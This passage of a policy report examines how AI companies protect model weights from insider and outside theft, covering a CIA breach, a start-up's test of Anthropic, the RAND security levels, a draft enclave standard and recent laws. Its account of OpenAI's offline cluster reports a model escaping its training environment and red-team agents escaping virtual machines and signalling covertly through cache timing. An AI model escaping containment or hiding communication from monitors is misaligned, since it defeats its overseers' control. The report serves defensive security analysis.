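The other case involved an outside company, Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of the U.S. government's Department of Government Efficiency. It tested Anthropic's security under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people who find and report flaws. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) relays the Washington Post's account of a draft report by Cathedral. The start-up said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the chat service Anthropic's staff use. They got in through flaws in other companies' business software. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same draft, the messages included discussions of advanced AI models.

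TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Anthropic confirmed Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, but said it had reached no source code or weights. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. In the reported parts of its statement, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied Cathedral's claim about Slack.

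The two companies also disagree about what the test means. Cathedral presented it as a warning about how badly America's most sensitive technology is defended. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral sells security tools, so it had a reason to make the finding sound alarming, and Anthropic had a reason to play it down. The most independent opinion comes from Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, who read the report at the Post's request. According to 凤凰网, he said that the problem was real and serious, that connections to outside software are a difficulty everywhere, and that Anthropic could have managed them better.

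If Cathedral's account is right, Anthropic protected its weights and code better than its conversations about them. The CIA likewise protected its finished tools better than its wiki and code, though Schulte was an insider and Cathedral got in through a supplier.

Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It says it has found no sign that anyone else used the flaws. Cathedral's agents worked fast and had permission to test, so we can't infer from the episode whether the same monitoring would have caught a spy who read a few messages a day.

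## Which protections exist, and who has adopted them?

Much of the vocabulary that AI companies use for the security of model weights comes from one study. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior people at leading AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, then described a security level to match each class:

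| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | An access log, limits on shared accounts, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
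| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Isolated weight storage, logs protected by hardware, occasional integrity tests of staff |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everybody who enters |

SL3 is the first level that requires defenses against insiders. A company can therefore reach SL2 without planning for a thief on its own staff, and RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system. SL3 covers both disgruntled employees and criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

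With its shared administrator passwords, DevLAN would have failed even SL1.

RAND calls the levels a rough guide, not a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

### Where RAND would start

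The study's early priorities are much more ordinary than an isolated network. They include moving all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, because many other controls depend on knowing where the copies are, and reducing the number of people who can access them. A RAND newsletter about the study lists reducing access among the steps companies can take right away, along with insider-threat programmes and outside red-teaming, in which hired testers attack a system as an intruder would.

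The experts disagreed most about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests easing the conflict with hardened interfaces, which are small, carefully reviewed programs that let researchers run or measure a model but make the weights difficult to copy.

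These measures would have helped on DevLAN, where the Confluence backup was an extra copy with weaker protection than the live system. According to prosecutors, one overlooked key was enough for the theft there. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, so that a thief who gets past one still faces another. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight.

### A sealed room for the weights

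In 2024 RAND wrote that no one could yet achieve SL5. The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 sets out what companies would have to start building now to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but according to the acknowledgments, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

The central idea is the weight enclave, the small inner zone described earlier for machines that need the weights. Each enclave is an isolated network inside a single building. Researchers do the rest of their work on a larger surrounding network, which is also cut off from the outside world.

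The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only those at the highest level, called custodians, may enter the secure rooms unescorted, and they must escort everyone else, including visiting technicians and staff one level down. Two authorised people must be present at all times. The rooms normally have no windows and allow no wireless devices. Applicants fill in a background form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and the company rescreens custodians every 13 months.

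Schulte had a clearance and worked in a locked vault, so vetting and thick walls might not have stopped him. The rules about what may run inside the enclave are more relevant to his case. The company must test and digitally sign every program before it goes in, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. According to prosecutors, Schulte worked on 20 April by typing commands into a live administrator session.

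Approved code and requests to the model can enter the boundary. Data from outside the company goes first to a separate area, where software checks it for material designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, and people review suspicious items. Results can leave, subject to the hardware cap discussed earlier. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of whom must be a custodian.

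Thiergart and colleagues also want AI processors whose memory the host computer can't access, even when an administrator controls that computer. Companies can't yet buy processors that fully provide this protection. In Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the isolation partly depends on the host's processor, and vendors generally don't promise that their designs will withstand physical attack. New security features take years to reach a finished chip, so a company has to ask for them long before it needs them.

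Several other requirements have similar problems. Nobody knows how to reliably detect manipulated data that a skilled attacker might send in, and according to the draft, solving this may take a scientific breakthrough. Private companies can't investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government can. Intensive staff monitoring may conflict with privacy laws in California and Illinois. An enclave as described would be hard to build today, but a company could adopt the rules about escorts, signed code and paired approval without waiting for new chips.

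### The CIA's recommendation A5

The CIA Task Force's proposal to separate knowledge, tools and people, mentioned earlier, was its recommendation A5. It covered hacking tools and zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed. The agency was to separate them with buildings and networks as well as rules. The CIA redacted any further detail.

Weight enclaves give models roughly the protection that A5 called for with tools. The sensitivity levels separate people, but the draft does less to separate knowledge. It counts research methods and code among a laboratory's critical assets, yet much of this would be on the larger network outside the enclave, where more people work. Someone there could still take a store of documents and source code, as Schulte did. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address this problem more directly.

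The CIA's director could order the agency to carry out A5, but an AI company can ignore the SL5 draft.

### What the companies say

Public statements about security mix promises with descriptions of what already exists. In a February 2025 draft framework, for example, xAI said it intended to have security that would stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it had put such security in place. Outsiders could not check what had changed in between.

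Later that month xAI sued Xuechen Li. If its allegations are true, an employee used a laptop to do at least part of what xAI said in its framework it could prevent.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 ties RAND's security levels to what a model can do. It recommends SL2 for a model that could give substantial help with serious cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate that research. RAND's levels address insider threats only from SL3 up, so the SL2 recommendation for the model that could help with cyberattacks doesn't cover them. The framework doesn't show whether Google protects such a model better than it recommends.

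In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to let only a core research team access a high-risk model, and only a small number of experts access a critical-risk model. It also promised to protect critical-risk models against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. That wording lets Meta decide how much protection would be too expensive.

Anthropic's account of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections mainly describes measures in place. When it activated them in May 2025, the company described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and a list of programs permitted on staff computers. But, as described earlier, the standard did not cover insiders in Schulte's position.

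In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy behind these levels. The new version relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports, and it drops the earlier promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Under the old policy, a more dangerous model in principle had to meet security requirements. Outsiders can measure the company against its public goals, but it can miss one without having to stop development.

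For several years, OpenAI has described some of its protections for model weights. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* summarises one account, in which several people had to approve access and the network allowed traffic only to listed destinations. The company also said that its red teams and an outside consultancy had tested its defences. The outside tests are stronger evidence than a company's description of its own controls, but the summary doesn't include their results.

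OpenAI has also said that it runs insider-risk programmes, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. But Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* relays a report from The Information that the company dismissed some members of the team responsible for this work. OpenAI confirmed that it had changed the team. The change could mean weaker protection or a reorganisation, and outsiders can't tell how many people run a programme just from knowing that it exists.

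After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was further tightening access to model weights. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company had also reduced standing privileges (access rights that accounts hold at all times) and was still improving how it collects and monitors security logs. These are sensible responses to faults that DevLAN also had, but they are the company's own claims.

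### OpenAI's offline cluster

The company gave a fuller account on 23 October 2026 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had removed live internet access while training its most capable models and built an "offline world" of saved web pages where they could still practise browsing and using software.

On 20 September a model escaped this first version by exploiting a mistake in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, strengthened the environment and resumed on 1 October, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026).

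Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents look for other ways out of the training environment, which still had a few connections for measurements, logging and login checks. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost all of these services, and that the flaws gave them limited internet access. OpenAI said the agents found no route they could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

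Sending logs to a separate server addresses one of DevLAN's faults by protecting the logs from an administrator like Schulte. But the connection to that server is another path out of the cluster, so it needs its own restrictions, including narrow limits on what it can carry.

The agents also escaped from virtual machines they had started inside, whereas Schulte already controlled the host and used it to change a virtual machine. An escape could give an intruder some of the control over the host that Schulte had. Some agents also found a way to signal to one another by changing data in a processor's cache and measuring how long it took to load.

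OpenAI reported the flaws to the affected suppliers, applied software patches and tightened its network rules. It has since made red-teaming continuous and included it in the evidence it reviews before training can proceed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that an internal safety group may review these decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

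This was a serious attempt to break the defences, and OpenAI published some embarrassing results, but it mainly tested whether models could escape. An employee who is allowed to read a checkpoint doesn't have to break out of a virtual machine. The same network restrictions might slow that employee down, though OpenAI's published findings are about the agents.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could comply with a weak but accurate framework.

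The law requires a company to follow its published framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company has done so. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law also protects employees from retaliation if they report certain dangers or violations, which may give outsiders a source of information besides the company's own announcements.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft results in death or injury. Copying a flagship model and quietly running it would not by itself meet that definition.

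New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach of requiring a published framework and, like California, lets companies choose most of their security measures. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on. Its voluntary code of practice explains one way to comply, and the code's security chapter is much more specific than the American laws. It asks companies to:

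- keep a secure register of all devices and locations where they store unreleased weights
- monitor access to those devices, with alerts when somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device
- limit the number of people who can reach weights without going through a hardened interface
- check the backgrounds of staff and contractors who could get access

The register would keep checkpoints from being forgotten, and the alerts could catch a copy on its way to a personal laptop. Neither would reveal a copy already moved to a device the company didn't know about. The code also calls for companies to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. A company that learns of a theft ten months late, as the CIA did, would have five days from then to report it.

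Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, though the AI Act's general duty still applies to its most powerful models in Europe. Signatories can replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same aims, so a company that signed may not keep the register.

### Who has to try to break in?

The CIA had certified DevLAN even though its daily security had become "woefully lax". Requirements that somebody tests by attacking the system have a better chance of revealing such a gap:

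| Source of the requirement | Must anyone attack the defences? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No general duty to do so |
| EU code of practice | It lists red-teaming and rewards for reported flaws, but allows alternatives |
| RAND's SL3 | Yes, by a well-funded outside team that also tests insider threats |
| RAND's SL4 | Yes, including attempts to get weights out by hand and with automated tools |
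| Draft SL5 standard | Yes, but the company chooses how often to test whether data can get out |

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would also let a company's own security chief approve its secure rooms. It lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval, a doubt the CIA's shadow IT also raised.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its main findings, and two research organisations assessed how the models had behaved. These outside checks covered only that incident and did not examine who could copy weights. Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic was a real attack by outsiders, but it didn't start with an employee's access.

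In 2016, US government auditors checked the NSA's claims about its privileged users and published their findings. There seems to be no comparable public audit of how an AI company secures its model weights.

A test based on Schulte's case would give an outside tester an ordinary researcher's account, with the access the researcher had before changing teams. The company would revoke the old access as it normally does, and the tester would then try to copy a checkpoint using whatever access remained. On DevLAN, a tester who tried every old credential after the 16 April clean-up should have found that one key still worked.
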